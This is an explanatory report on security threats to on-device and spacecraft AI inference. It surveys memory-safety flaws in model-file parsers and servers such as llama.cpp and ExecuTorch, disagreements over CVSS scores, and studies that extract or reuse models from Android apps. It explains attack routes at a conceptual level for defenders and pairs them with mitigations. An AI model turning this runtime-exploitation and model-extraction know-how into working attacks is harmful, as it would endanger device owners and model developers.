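# Security threats to AI inference on edge devices and spacecraft: the published evidence

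## How AI models run on edge devices and spacecraft, and where attackers can reach them

Inference means running a trained model on new data to get an output. In edge inference, the model runs on a device close to where the data arise, such as a phone, a sensor, a car or a satellite. Many AI services instead run in data centres, where a server receives a request over the internet, runs the model and sends back the answer. Developers usually train an edge model elsewhere and then compress it to fit the device, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues explain in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). With the model on the device, answers arrive faster, personal data can stay there, and the system keeps working when the connection drops.

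Running a model on a device gives attackers more access to it. An outsider can send queries to a model in a data centre but normally cannot reach the file that stores it or the chip that runs it. Once a company ships the model inside an app, anyone who installs the app has a copy of that file and can study it.

Satellites use on-board inference (running the model on the spacecraft instead of on the ground) because their cameras can collect more data than their radios can send down, and clouds spoil many of the pictures. The European Space Agency (ESA) tested this approach with Φ-sat-1, an experiment aboard a satellite about the size of a shoebox. An AI chip filtered out cloudy images so that the radio link carried only usable ones, according to ESA's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation*. The satellite launched on 3 September 2020, and eoPortal's *PhiSat-1 & -2 Nanosatellite Mission*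 now lists the mission as complete. Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021), in *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, describe it as the first official attempt to run a deep neural network on a dedicated accelerator (a chip built to speed up neural-network arithmetic) aboard a satellite. Its successor, launched in August 2024, still discards cloudy images and can also detect ships and areas hit by wildfire, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025).

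### One picture, four layers

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in mobile apps, divides these AI systems into four layers: input handling, the model file, the inference engine and hardware isolation. A satellite that sorts its own images works in much the same way.

Input handling turns raw sensor readings into the array of numbers that the model expects. In a phone app, this may mean little more than shrinking a photo. Φ-sat-1's camera recorded many wavelengths of light at once, so its data needed more processing. According to eoPortal, on-board software corrected the raw data for known distortions, built a stack of images with one per wavelength, and loaded the stack into the accelerator. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020), published shortly before launch, presented the cloud-detection model, which took three wavelengths in tiles of 512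 by 512 pixels, each covering about 30 km by 30 km of ground. If someone alters the pixels at this stage, the later layers process the altered picture as if it were the real scene.

The model file stores the trained model's structure, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the data needed to load it. Phone developers use formats such as those of LiteRT, Core ML and ExecuTorch. CloudScout's file also held hardware settings, such as how many of the chip's processing cores to use. It took up 2.1 MB. The mission had limited it to 5 MB so that engineers could send up a replacement over the satellite's narrow uplink. To suit the chip, the engineers also stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Storing weights in fewer bits so that a model fits a small device is called quantisation. Giuffrida and colleagues warn that the conversion can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. They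 therefore imposed the 16-bit limit during training and tested the result on the target chip.

The inference engine, or runtime, is the software that loads the model file and computes the outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, describe this process on a satellite with a larger computer. The engine copies the weights and the input from storage into working memory, where intermediate results also stay, and the processors do the arithmetic. This gives attackers two openings. The model file is complicated, and a malicious file can exploit a bug in the code that reads it to attack the device. A developer who encrypts the file in storage must also decrypt it before an ordinary engine can use it, which leaves a readable copy in memory.

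Hardware isolation is meant to close the second opening. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that other software on the device cannot read or change. Developers can run all of the inference inside it, only selected layers or weights, or none. Φsat-2 has a simpler kind of separation, in which AI applications run in their own region of memory so that a malfunction in one does not affect the flight software. This protects the satellite from a faulty AI application, whereas a TEE is meant to protect the model and its computation from the rest of the device.

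CloudScout's chip took 325 milliseconds and drew 1.8 watts to calculate the probability that a tile was cloudy, which the mission defined as at least 70% cloud cover. A clear picture marked cloudy is lost for good, while a cloudy one that gets through only wastes some bandwidth, so the team doubled the training penalty for the first error. Before launch, the model was right 92% of the time, and clear tiles wrongly marked cloudy made up about 1% of the total. The test covered all 43,092 images in the dataset, including those used for training, so the model's real performance was probably slightly worse. On 24 deliberately difficult scenes, it got 8 wrong. In one of them, a view of the Aral Sea with ice, clouds covered 35% of the picture and the model gave a 99% probability that it was cloudy.

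No attacker caused that error, but it matters for security. Operators who receive only the pictures that pass the filter have little evidence to show whether a picture was discarded by mistake or because of tampering. The first plan for Φsat-2 addressed this only during testing, when engineers would download the images along with the model's outputs and compare them. In routine operation, the satellite was to send down only the outputs. The team changed that plan during commissioning, and by July 2025 ESA was also giving users a collection of image data from an earlier stage of processing to help developers build and train their applications.

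### Phones, microcontrollers and satellite chips

How much of this an engineer can protect depends on the hardware. A microcontroller, a single-chip computer used in devices such as remote sensors and wearables, typically has about 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), and runs on milliwatts or less. Even the high-performance example in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) has only 512 KB of memory and 2 MB of storage.

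Small satellites often carry an SoC FPGA, a chip that combines ordinary processors with logic that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Φ-sat-1 instead used a commercial vision processor. In *AegisSat*, Li, Novruzov and colleagues (2026) list about 40 published SoC FPGA designs for aerospace AI, at least eight of them for cloud detection, and say that none of these works systematically addresses the platform's security. The satellite figures in the table come from *Evaluating Four FPGA-accelerated Space Use Cases based on Neural Network Algorithms*, for which Antunes, Al Hafiz and colleagues (2026) ran models on a development board common in space prototyping.

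| | Phone | Microcontroller | SoC FPGA on a small satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gigabytes | About 128 KB working memory, 1 MB storage | 4.75 MB inside the rewirable logic, plus external memory |
| Power | Rechargeable battery, typically a few watts | Milliwatts or less, often from a small battery | 1.5–6.75 W for the chip during inference |
| Physical access | The owner; an attacker can also use a phone of their own | Anyone who can reach the sensor | Practically nobody after launch |
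| Updating | Routine, through an app store | Varies; harder for scattered devices with poor connections | By radio, when a ground station is in view |

Quantisation is so common because memory is limited, as the memory row shows. Antunes and colleagues tested one model that forecasts the Sun's X-ray output and has about 3.06 million weights. These would take up about 12 MB at 32 bits each, but at 8 bits they need only about 3 MB and fit on the chip, where the model ran 34 times as fast as on the board's ordinary processor.

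The loss of accuracy varies. Antunes and colleagues saw a noticeable loss when they converted already trained models to 8 bits. In *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats*, Cratere, Farissi and colleagues (2025) lost at most 0.6% on four cloud detectors, even after also removing many of the weights. Either way, the model on the device differs numerically from the one the engineers trained, so checking the original does not cover the converted copy.

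Small memories and processors also limit the defences. According to an earlier review of microcontrollers cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, standard encrypted connections are too demanding for such devices, but secure boot, in which the device checks each piece of software cryptographically before running it, is workable.

Some satellites have more memory. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran vision-language models, which process pictures and written instructions together, on two satellites whose computers have 16 GB and 64 GB. Another satellite, YAM-9, carries Google DeepMind's Gemma 3. Operators can give it a new task by uploading a prompt, which previously required writing and revalidating software, as Nield (2026) reports in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*. Only two live captures had taken place in orbit by July 2026.

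### Hard to touch, hard to repair

After launch, attackers cannot open a satellite's case, attach a probe or swap a memory chip, as they could with a phone or a roadside sensor. They would have to tamper with the hardware earlier, in the factory or elsewhere in the supply chain.

A satellite's distance also makes it hard for its owner to respond to an attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Infrastructure in Space* that engineers normally cannot repair hardware after launch and can communicate with a satellite only during limited contact windows. An administrator who suspects tampering can unplug a server and rebuild it from a clean disk, but a satellite operator has to diagnose the problem from the available telemetry and fix it with whatever commands still work. A faulty update may break the software needed to receive a correction. Radiation can also corrupt files, so a corrupted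 file is weak evidence of an attack.

For this reason, engineers put considerable effort into making updates reversible. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe SateLight, an update system on the BUPT-2 satellite. It rebuilds each new version on board from the parts that have changed, and can return to the previous version if something fails. SateLight cut update transmission time by 57% on average. Li, Novruzov and colleagues propose a broader set of protections for SoC FPGAs that combines secure boot, authenticated updates and a similar ability to return to the previous version after a failed update.

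The update channel is the operator's main tool for repairs and also the obvious route for an attacker. Engineers could replace CloudScout's weights by radio command, and ESA's *Φsat-2 gets two new AI apps* describes how whole applications can be sent to that satellite after launch. Anyone who gained control of those channels could do the same from the ground. On YAM-9, a short piece of text might be enough to change what the satellite looks for. Security therefore probably depends more on how well the operator authenticates uploads than on how far the satellite is from an attacker.

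### Where an attacker can stand

Huang, Zheng and colleagues sort attackers by what they can get at: the inputs, the model file or the running computation.

An attacker who controls inputs can change what goes into the model without altering the model or the device. For example, someone might alter a road sign so that a car's vision system misclassifies it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider this kind of access one of the less practical on phones, because users normally choose where to point their own cameras. An Earth-observation satellite, however, photographs land that other people control. Coarse resolution offers some protection. Each CloudScout pixel covered 60 m by 60 m, so a small object on the ground would have blurred into its surroundings. This protection is shrinking as resolution improves, with Φsat-2 resolving about 5 m.

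An attacker with access to the model file can copy or change it. For example, a competitor could install a photo app on their own phone and extract its model. On phones, this is often the most practical way to attack a model, because the developer has already delivered the file to the user. Extracting the file from an orbiting satellite is harder, but copies also exist on the ground, with the people who trained the model and on the computers that prepare uploads.

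In the third position, the attacker observes the computation itself, either in memory or through indirect signs such as the chip's power draw. This is fairly easy on a device the attacker owns and much harder on someone else's. Li, Novruzov and colleagues consider the case of a shared satellite whose operator rents out computing time. The attacker is a paying customer who is allowed to upload a model or a circuit to the same chip as the other customers, and can try to pick up information that leaks from their workloads.

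### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers usually divide the possible harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when a company's private model ends up in a rival's product. Integrity fails when someone swaps a cloud detector for a version that marks clear pictures as cloudy, so the satellite deletes images its owner wanted. Huang, Zheng and colleagues add accountability, which means that owners should be able to prove a stolen copy is theirs.

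Availability fails when the model cannot give an answer in time, or at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary inference on one satellite raised the temperature inside the computer's enclosure from 45°C to the 55°C limit in 48 seconds, at which point the spacecraft cut the power. An attacker who made each inference heavier could cause the shutdown sooner. The attack might also be hard to notice, because the same satellites already lose power or restart without being attacked, as often as once a minute in the worst recorded cases.

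### What the evidence can show

Public evidence about these attacks comes in several forms, which show different things. A CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities, shows that certain versions of a program had a flaw. A field measurement, such as a count of apps with unprotected models, shows how common an exposure is. A laboratory experiment shows that an attack can work with the equipment and access the researchers allowed themselves. A spacecraft simulation shows this only to the extent that it resembles the real spacecraft. Risk ratings record expert judgement, and literature surveys show what researchers have chosen to study. None of these shows how often attacks occur. That requires incident records, which omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

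## Code-execution flaws disclosed in inference software

Most of the CVE records below concern memory-safety flaws, which are programming errors that let an inference engine read or write memory outside its allotted region. The worst could let an attacker run their own code on the device and control the engine, its model and anything else the surrounding program can access, such as a user's files.

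### Why loading a model is risky

A model file begins by listing the number of tensors it contains (arrays of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), the dimensions of each, and the offset, or position, where its data start. The engine multiplies the dimensions to work out how many bytes a tensor needs, reserves that much memory and copies the data in. Most engines use C or C++ for speed, and these languages leave it to the programmer to check that the data fit.

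The descriptions in ordinary model files are correct, so a missing check can go unnoticed for years. But an attacker can write any number into the description. If the engine uses that number without checking it, the data may overrun the reserved space and overwrite adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, or a heap buffer overflow if it happens in the heap, the pool of memory from which a program reserves space as it runs.

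Sometimes an engine has the check, but the arithmetic leading up to it is wrong. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large to fit wraps round to a smaller number, which is called an integer overflow. An 8-bit counter holds only 0 to 255, so adding 200 and 100 wraps round at 256 and gives 44. An engine that made this mistake would reserve 44 bytes and then copy in 300. Real engines count in 32 or 64 bits, where the same thing happens at much larger numbers.

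Writing past the end of a buffer often just crashes the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of code that the program is about to run, and an attacker who can overwrite that address can redirect the program. Modern operating systems load code at random addresses to make this harder, so an attacker often needs a second flaw that reveals memory addresses. This is one reason many of these records describe code execution only as a possibility.

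### Flaws that need a malicious file

In August 2025 Meta disclosed several flaws in the model-loading code of ExecuTorch, its engine for phones and other small devices. NVD's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a heap buffer overflow. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025), from a European catalogue, covers a group of related overflows that can crash the engine and might allow code execution. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025) describes an integer overflow that makes the engine reserve too little memory, much as in the 8-bit example. OSV's *GHSA-hj95-mhgf-jxc4* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source packages, describes a related flaw, CVE-2025-30404, that can make reserved memory regions overlap.

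Meta corrected all of these. For CVE-2025-54951, OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-r669-48pf* (2025) gives 0.7.0 as the first safe release of the Python, Android and Swift packages. But developers build ExecuTorch into their apps, so a phone stays vulnerable until the developer rebuilds the app and the user installs the new version.

llama.cpp, a popular engine for running language models on personal hardware, needed two fixes for integer overflows in the function that reads its model files, which use the GGUF format. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) described an overflow that could let a malicious file read or write outside the reserved memory. Eight months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) described a similar overflow in the same function and explained that the earlier fix had "overlooked some areas". Users who had installed the July fix were still exposed until they updated to build b8146.

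GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) followed twelve days later and describes an integer overflow in the code that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. The developers had already fixed it in build b7824. llama.cpp numbers its builds in order, so a user who updated only to b7824 would still have had CVE-2026-27940. It is therefore safer to check an installed build against every known flaw than against only the latest announcement.

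### Flaws that an attacker can reach over a network

The flaws above all require an attacker to get a malicious file loaded, but others require only a connection to the device. llama.cpp's optional RPC server, which lets several machines run one model together, has no built-in authentication. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), published on 26 November, describes an error that lets anyone who can connect to this server write outside the reserved memory, and so crash the server or run code.

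Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the llama.cpp flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server on builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released the fix, build b12658, two days before the disclosure. In their documentation, they had already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network.

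This component has a history of such flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes one from April 2026 that let an unauthenticated attacker read and write the program's memory. The developers fixed it in b8492, but that fix was also incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (August 2026) notes that the developers had added one missing check but still did not validate related fields, and that the public report closed automatically because nobody had acted on it. The November flaw entered the code even later. A device that runs its model on a single computer does not need the RPC server, so leaving it out removes all these flaws.

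Attackers can exploit some file-parsing flaws over a network. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes one in Ollama, a tool for running language models locally. An attacker could upload a malicious GGUF file to an Ollama server and ask it to quantise the model. The server would then read beyond the intended memory and write what it found into the new model, where the attacker could retrieve it. The attacker would need no access to the machine beyond the ability to upload.

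### The ten flaws presented at DEF CON

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports the largest single set of findings, ten flaws in llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach, researchers at the security company Cyera, presented them at the hacking conference DEF CON in August. They examined three places where llama.cpp accepts outside input: the layer that connects it to Android apps, its bundled web server (llama-server), and the description at the start of a model file.

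The two attacks that Tokarev and Itach explain in most detail exploit use-after-free errors, in which one part of a program releases memory while another part is still using it. In an Android app, this can happen when the user leaves the chat screen while the model is still running in the background. Tokarev and Itach used this error to run their own code with the app's privileges. Android's protections block ordinary system commands, but code with those privileges could still read the app's private files or steal stored credentials. The attack requires that the app be built on llama.cpp's old sample code for Android and that the attacker have a way to influence the inputs that reach the engine.

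The developers replaced that sample code in December 2025. Tokarev and Itach consider the Android flaw only partly fixed, because the new version still lacks locks on memory that several parts of a program share. NVD's *CVE-2026-43622* (2026) describes another error in the old code, which reserved memory with one routine and released it with an incompatible one.

CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 affect llama-server and have the highest scores of the ten, at 9.2. An operator can set the server to unload its model when idle, and a request that arrives at the wrong moment may then use memory that the server has just released. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that an attack requires this option to be on and the request to arrive within a narrow window. In about one of every 100 attempts, Tokarev and Itach controlled what the server read. They did not go on to run code, which they say would take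 further work, including a way round the random placement of code in memory. The 9.2 score is therefore based on a worse outcome than they demonstrated.

The other flaws also differ in the access they require. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes one that leaks memory addresses, which would help an attacker exploit a different flaw. To use the leak, an attacker must already be able to write to the folder where the server saves its state.

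Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw in July 2025. The project closed several of the reports without a fix, and MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, never assigned CVE numbers despite months of requests. VulnCheck, a company that can also assign them, did so in May 2026. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws still had no fix in the build that Tokarev and Itach tested, so they later published their own patches.

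In the meantime, ngxson's *security* (2026), a revision that the developers accepted on 11 January, had narrowed the range of bugs that the project treats as vulnerabilities. A project with few maintainers has good reason to do this when it receives many reports, but the number of advisories it publishes then depends partly on how it defines a vulnerability.

### Comparable flaws in other engines

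The same mistake in calculating sizes appears in several other engines. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists CVE-2022-23559 in TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, where a malicious model can make a multiplication overflow and cause reads or writes outside the heap region. In CVE-2021-29605, also listed in AVID, the size calculation can overflow into a negative number. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627* describes a 2026 case in Arm NN, an engine for Arm processors. Arm NN multiplies a tensor's dimensions in 32 bits without checking for overflow, so a malicious TensorFlow Lite file can make it read past the end of the reserved memory.

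Records for ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine, describe milder effects. The security company Aikido (2026) lists a flaw, fixed in version 1.24.2, that could leak memory to someone who controls the model's inputs. In another entry, Aikido (2026) reports that a malformed model could crash the engine until version 1.24.1. *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, names onnxruntime as the affected component, but the faulty code is in the separate ONNX library, which defines the file format. A team that checked only its version of ONNX Runtime could miss this flaw.

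OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24268* describes a heap buffer overflow that could allow code execution in TensorRT, Nvidia's engine for its own accelerators. Engines such as TensorRT and Arm NN run on top of the accelerator's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. Drivers usually have more privileges than an app, so a similar flaw in a driver could expose the whole device even if the app runs in a sandbox.

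llama.cpp has far more recent records in this section than LiteRT, but that does not make it the less safe of the two. It is a popular target for security researchers, adds features quickly and includes network servers, which LiteRT does not.

### Testing the severity scores

A CVSS score rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on stated assumptions about access and impact. The scores for these flaws differ more than the flaws do. CVE-2026-137567 is the only flaw in the table that an attacker can reach directly over a network. The others require the victim's software to load or run a malicious model.

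| Flaw | Engine | Score (CVSS version) | Route the score assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54951 | ExecuTorch | 9.8 (3.1) | Network, no user action |
| CVE-2025-54952 | ExecuTorch | 9.8 (3.1) | Network, no user action |
| CVE-2025-54952, rated again | ExecuTorch | 5.9 (4.0) | Local, with user action |
| CVE-2025-53630 | llama.cpp | 8.9 (4.0) | Network, no user action |
| CVE-2026-27940 | llama.cpp | 7.8 (3.1) | Local, with user action |
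| CVE-2026-33298 | llama.cpp | 7.8 (3.1) | Local, with user action |
| CVE-2022-41894 | TensorFlow Lite | 7.1 (3.1) | Network, with user action and a low-privilege account |
| CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp RPC server | 9.3 (4.0) | Network, no user action |

The gap between 9.8 and 7.8 comes entirely from assumptions about whether the attack arrives over a network and whether a user has to do something. For flaws like these, version 3.1 adds an impact value to an exploitability value and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. According to GCVE, the ExecuTorch flaw CVE-2025-54951 has an impact of 5.9 and an exploitability of 3.9. The security company Intruder gives CVE-2026-27940 the same impact but an exploitability of 1.8. By the same formula, a network attack that needs user action scores 8.8, and a local attack that needs none scores 8.4.

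Meta did not score these flaws itself. The 9.8 ratings came from NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, and from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as Enginsight's *CVE-2025-54949* and *CVE-2025-54952* show. However, GCVE's *GHSA-33r8-vrx9-rmcv* (2025), an advisory that GitHub's staff reviewed, rates CVE-2025-54952 "moderate", and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026), from a database of flaws in Python packages, gives it 5.9. The 5.9 is not directly comparable with the 9.8, because it uses a newer version of CVSS and takes account of the lack of any reported exploit. But it is also based on a local attack with user action, whereas NIST and CISA assumed a remote attack without it.

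The two llama.cpp overflows, CVE-2025-53630 and CVE-2026-27940, are an even closer match because they are the same kind of error in the same function and GitHub issued both records. However, one is scored as a network attack that requires no user action, and the other as a local attack that requires user action.

The official guidance can support either rating. Under the definition in MedCrypt's *Understand the CVSS Vulnerability Scoring System*, a "local" attack includes tricking someone into opening a malicious document, which fits a person who downloads and loads a model. But engines are libraries that other programs build on, and the *User Guide* for version 3.1 tells analysts to score a library for the reasonable worst case. In one review of another product's scores, NVD analysts changed "local" to "network" because it was unclear whether a program might expose the library to a network.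 In a different review, they changed "network" to "local" because the vulnerable component parsed the file locally. The security company Tripwire found that the guide for an earlier version gave contradictory instructions for malicious PDF files.

How model files reach a particular device is a better guide to its risk than either score. The 9.8 fits a service that automatically loads models uploaded by strangers. If a sensor only ever loads the one model in its signed firmware, an attacker would first have to compromise the build or update system, so even 7.8 probably overstates the risk. But a 7.8 can also make a flaw seem less urgent than it is. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, warns that many organisations rush out patches only for "critical" flaws, those scored 9.0 or above, and so delay fixing flaws that let a remote attacker run code through a malicious file.

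The score also does not indicate how likely an attack is. Rapid7 (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. CISA recorded a public proof of concept for CVE-2026-33298, rated 7.8, but none for CVE-2025-54951, rated 9.8. EPSS, a statistical estimate of the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, was similar for both in October 2026, at about 0.5% and 0.7% respectively.

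### What a count of CVEs misses

Some flaws have no CVE number. The oss-security *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a public mailing list in May, describes further errors in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers and labels at least one of them only a "CVE candidate". Aikido listed both of its ONNX Runtime flaws before they had CVE numbers. A scanner that checks software for known CVEs would have missed all of these flaws at the time.

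The existing CVE numbers are not a consistent count of flaws. CVE-2025-54951 covers a group of overflows, while CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 share one cause and one fix. Tokarev and Itach also give their Android attack the number CVE-2026-70640, which is outside the block of ten they list. A count of entries labelled 2026 would also include OSV's *PYSEC-2026-936* (2026), a new listing of a TensorFlow Lite flaw from 2022.

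A record that lists a fixed version doesn't show how many devices run it. Tokarev and Itach name Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products built on llama.cpp, and each product must adopt a fix before its users benefit. Linux distributions also package their own copies. On 12 August, Chamberlain (2026) opened *Bug 2514596* to track CVE-2026-43631 in the Fedora distribution, more than two months after the researchers had found the flaw unpatched.

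Public records of actual attacks on these engines are scarce. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Neither CVE-2026-137567 nor CVE-2026-34159 was in it when ThreatRoundup and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) compiled their records. OffSeq found no reports that the TensorRT flaw had been exploited by 28 November 2026. Attacks on edge devices could still have gone unnoticed, because a sensor or phone app that crashes while loading a file seldom leaves a record that anyone examines.

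### Defences

Owners can patch known flaws only if they know which engine a product contains. A useful inventory lists every app and device with its engine, the exact build and the libraries that read model files. Developers may fix a flaw only partly, so they should also rerun the file that exposed it, and variants of that file, after each update.

A developer can sign each model with a private key, and the device can check the signature with the matching public key. The device must do this before the inference engine parses the file, because parsing a malicious file exposes the vulnerable code. Satellite operators can protect models sent by radio in the same way. For users who download models, *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025), the llama.cpp project's guidance for untrusted networks, recommends comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated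 from its contents, with a known-good value. These checks can confirm where a file came from or that nobody has changed it, but not that the trusted publisher's original file is safe. Signatures also fail to protect the device if an attacker has stolen the signing key.

If a program must accept untrusted models, its developers can run the engine in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to other files or the network. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* recommends this. Phones already isolate apps from each other, but the Android attack shows that code that takes over the engine can still reach everything inside the same app. Running the engine in a separate process, without access to the app's credentials, would limit what the attacker could reach. Φsat-2 gives AI applications a separate memory region for a similar purpose. Many microcontrollers lack the hardware for this kind of isolation,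 so they depend more on checking files before loading them.

Developers can find many parser flaws by fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of malformed files and checks for crashes. Fuzzing works best with a tool that detects accesses outside the permitted memory even when they do not cause a crash. Tokarev and Itach used such a tool, AddressSanitizer, to confirm the llama-server flaw, but they had found it by reading the code and working out what could happen if two tasks overlapped. Testing with malformed files can easily miss this kind of error. Fuzzing also tests only the code it reaches, so developers need separate tests for file parsers and network servers.

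Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Swift prevent most of these errors by checking each memory access or rejecting unsafe code before it runs. Rewriting a whole engine would be expensive, but a team could start with the part that reads model files, which is small compared with the arithmetic code. An app written in such a language remains exposed if it calls a C++ engine, as the Android apps did. A parser written in a safe language must still check the sizes in the file against the file's actual length and limit memory use, because otherwise a malicious file could make the program reserve all the memory on the device and crash it.

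## How many phone apps leave their models exposed

Someone who has a device may be able to copy the models on it. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, by Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), was the first large study of how well phone apps protect their models. As an indication of a copy's value, it reports that Face++, a supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. A copy also lets an attacker test in private, as often as they like, which inputs fool the model. This matters most when the model is used for security. The study found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph, and more than 100 banking and loan apps that ran models on the phone.

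### How researchers count exposed models

An Android app is distributed as a package, a compressed archive that anyone can download and unpack. Researchers collect thousands of packages and search each one for an inference engine and for files that look like models. Software can usually separate the encrypted files from the readable ones because encrypted data look random, while ordinary model files contain regular patterns.

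Testing whether the encryption protects the model takes longer. The researchers install the app on their own phone, use the feature that needs the model, and check whether a readable copy appears in the app's memory. Someone usually has to operate each app by hand, and a bank's app may not start its face check unless the user has an account.

Sun and colleagues' software can miss both apps that use AI models and the models themselves. In a trial on 219 apps known to use AI models, it overlooked 30, all of which used engines it did not recognise. In the main study, it found an engine but no model in 109 apps, probably because they download the model after installation.

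### Models stored without encryption

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found models in 1,468 of them. Of these, 602 apps (41%) stored their models unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

The share of apps with exposed models differed greatly between stores. On Google Play, only 47 of the 178 apps with models encrypted them, which left about three-quarters exposed. Developers on the Chinese stores, which supplied 88% of the apps with models, used encryption more often. This may be partly because many of them bought ready-made models from SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company whose software includes encryption.

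The share also depends on whether one counts apps or models, because a single app can contain dozens of models. Of the 6,522 models in the study, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected, although the paper reports 77%.

In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024), Nayan, Guo and colleagues later ran the same software on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 to 2023. They found 16,500 model files, of which 48.81% were unprotected. Many were identical copies in different apps. Of the roughly 3,000 distinct models, 33.83% were unprotected, so unprotected models must have been copied between apps more often than encrypted ones. The 16,500 models include encrypted ones that Nayan's team located but did not extract, although Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe them all as extracted.

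Both percentages are below the earlier 65%, but the two studies covered different app stores and years, so the difference does not show that developers had become more careful. In Nayan and colleagues' sample, the unprotected share rose over the four years.

The share of apps counted as unprotected depends even more on how protection is defined. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) examined 1,511 popular apps from Google Play. About 27% used models in ordinary readable formats, 6% used encrypted models, and 68% used custom formats that standard tools cannot open. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, and by that rule 94% of these apps would be unprotected. If custom formats also count, the figure falls to 27%. A custom format slows an attacker down, but anyone who works it out can read every model stored in it.

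A readable model is not always a loss to its owner. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that over 60% of the models in commercial apps are similar in structure to models that Google distributes on TensorFlow Hub, a public library. A developer who ships one of these public models unchanged has no secret to protect, though weights retrained on private data may still be valuable.

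### Why encryption helps only partly

Encryption protects a model in the app store and in the phone's storage. But an ordinary inference engine needs a readable copy of the model in memory, where the phone's owner can inspect it while the model is running.

Sun and colleagues tried to recover models from 82 apps that appeared to encrypt them. They got the AI feature to start in 29 apps and recovered readable models from 18 of those, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). The other 53 apps provide little evidence about encryption, because their AI features were never started. Many developers buy models from the same suppliers, so the recovered models, with the same protection, appeared in 347 apps.

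Extra layers of encryption did not protect the models in one loan app. The app encrypted each model, bundled the encrypted files and encrypted the bundle, but the researchers still found readable models in memory. Of 15 recovered models that the paper describes in detail, 12 were still readable just before the memory holding them was released. Erasing each copy as soon as the engine had finished with it would have left attackers less time to extract it.

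Later attempts with the same method were less successful. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps would not run with the monitoring software, and others demanded a local phone number or bank account, so the encryption often went untested. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot in which the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some recovered copies lacked the information needed to use them, and some apps decrypted their models with code that the software did not recognise. The researchers then extended the method to fill in some of the missing information. The 2020 software's failure to extract a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from someone willing to adapt the software.

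Encryption does make models much more work to copy. Software can extract unencrypted models from thousands of app packages automatically, whereas Sun and colleagues set aside two hours for each app with an encrypted model. That much work is enough to discourage bulk collection, but not a competitor who wants one particular model. A TEE could keep the decrypted model out of an attacker's reach, but 54% of the apps with models used the phone's graphics processor, which software inside a TEE cannot easily use.

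Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

### Using a model without copying it

An attacker may not need to copy the model out of the app. Ren and colleagues built software that finds where the app's own code calls the model. The app then decrypts and runs the model as usual, but on inputs the attacker chooses.

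The researchers began with 427,471 free apps on Google Play in September 2021 and kept the 1,511 in which they could confirm a working AI feature. In 1,250 of these (82.73%), they could run the feature on their own inputs and get correct results. That percentage is the share of apps whose AI feature outsiders could reuse, not the share from which the researchers extracted a model.

The method worked on 92% of the apps with custom formats, 68% of those with readable models and 45% of those with encrypted ones, though the last figure is based on only 85 apps. Protection alone doesn't explain these differences, because the readable models should then have been the easiest. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and attributed them mainly to the limits of their analysis tools, so the apps on which the method failed were not necessarily better protected.

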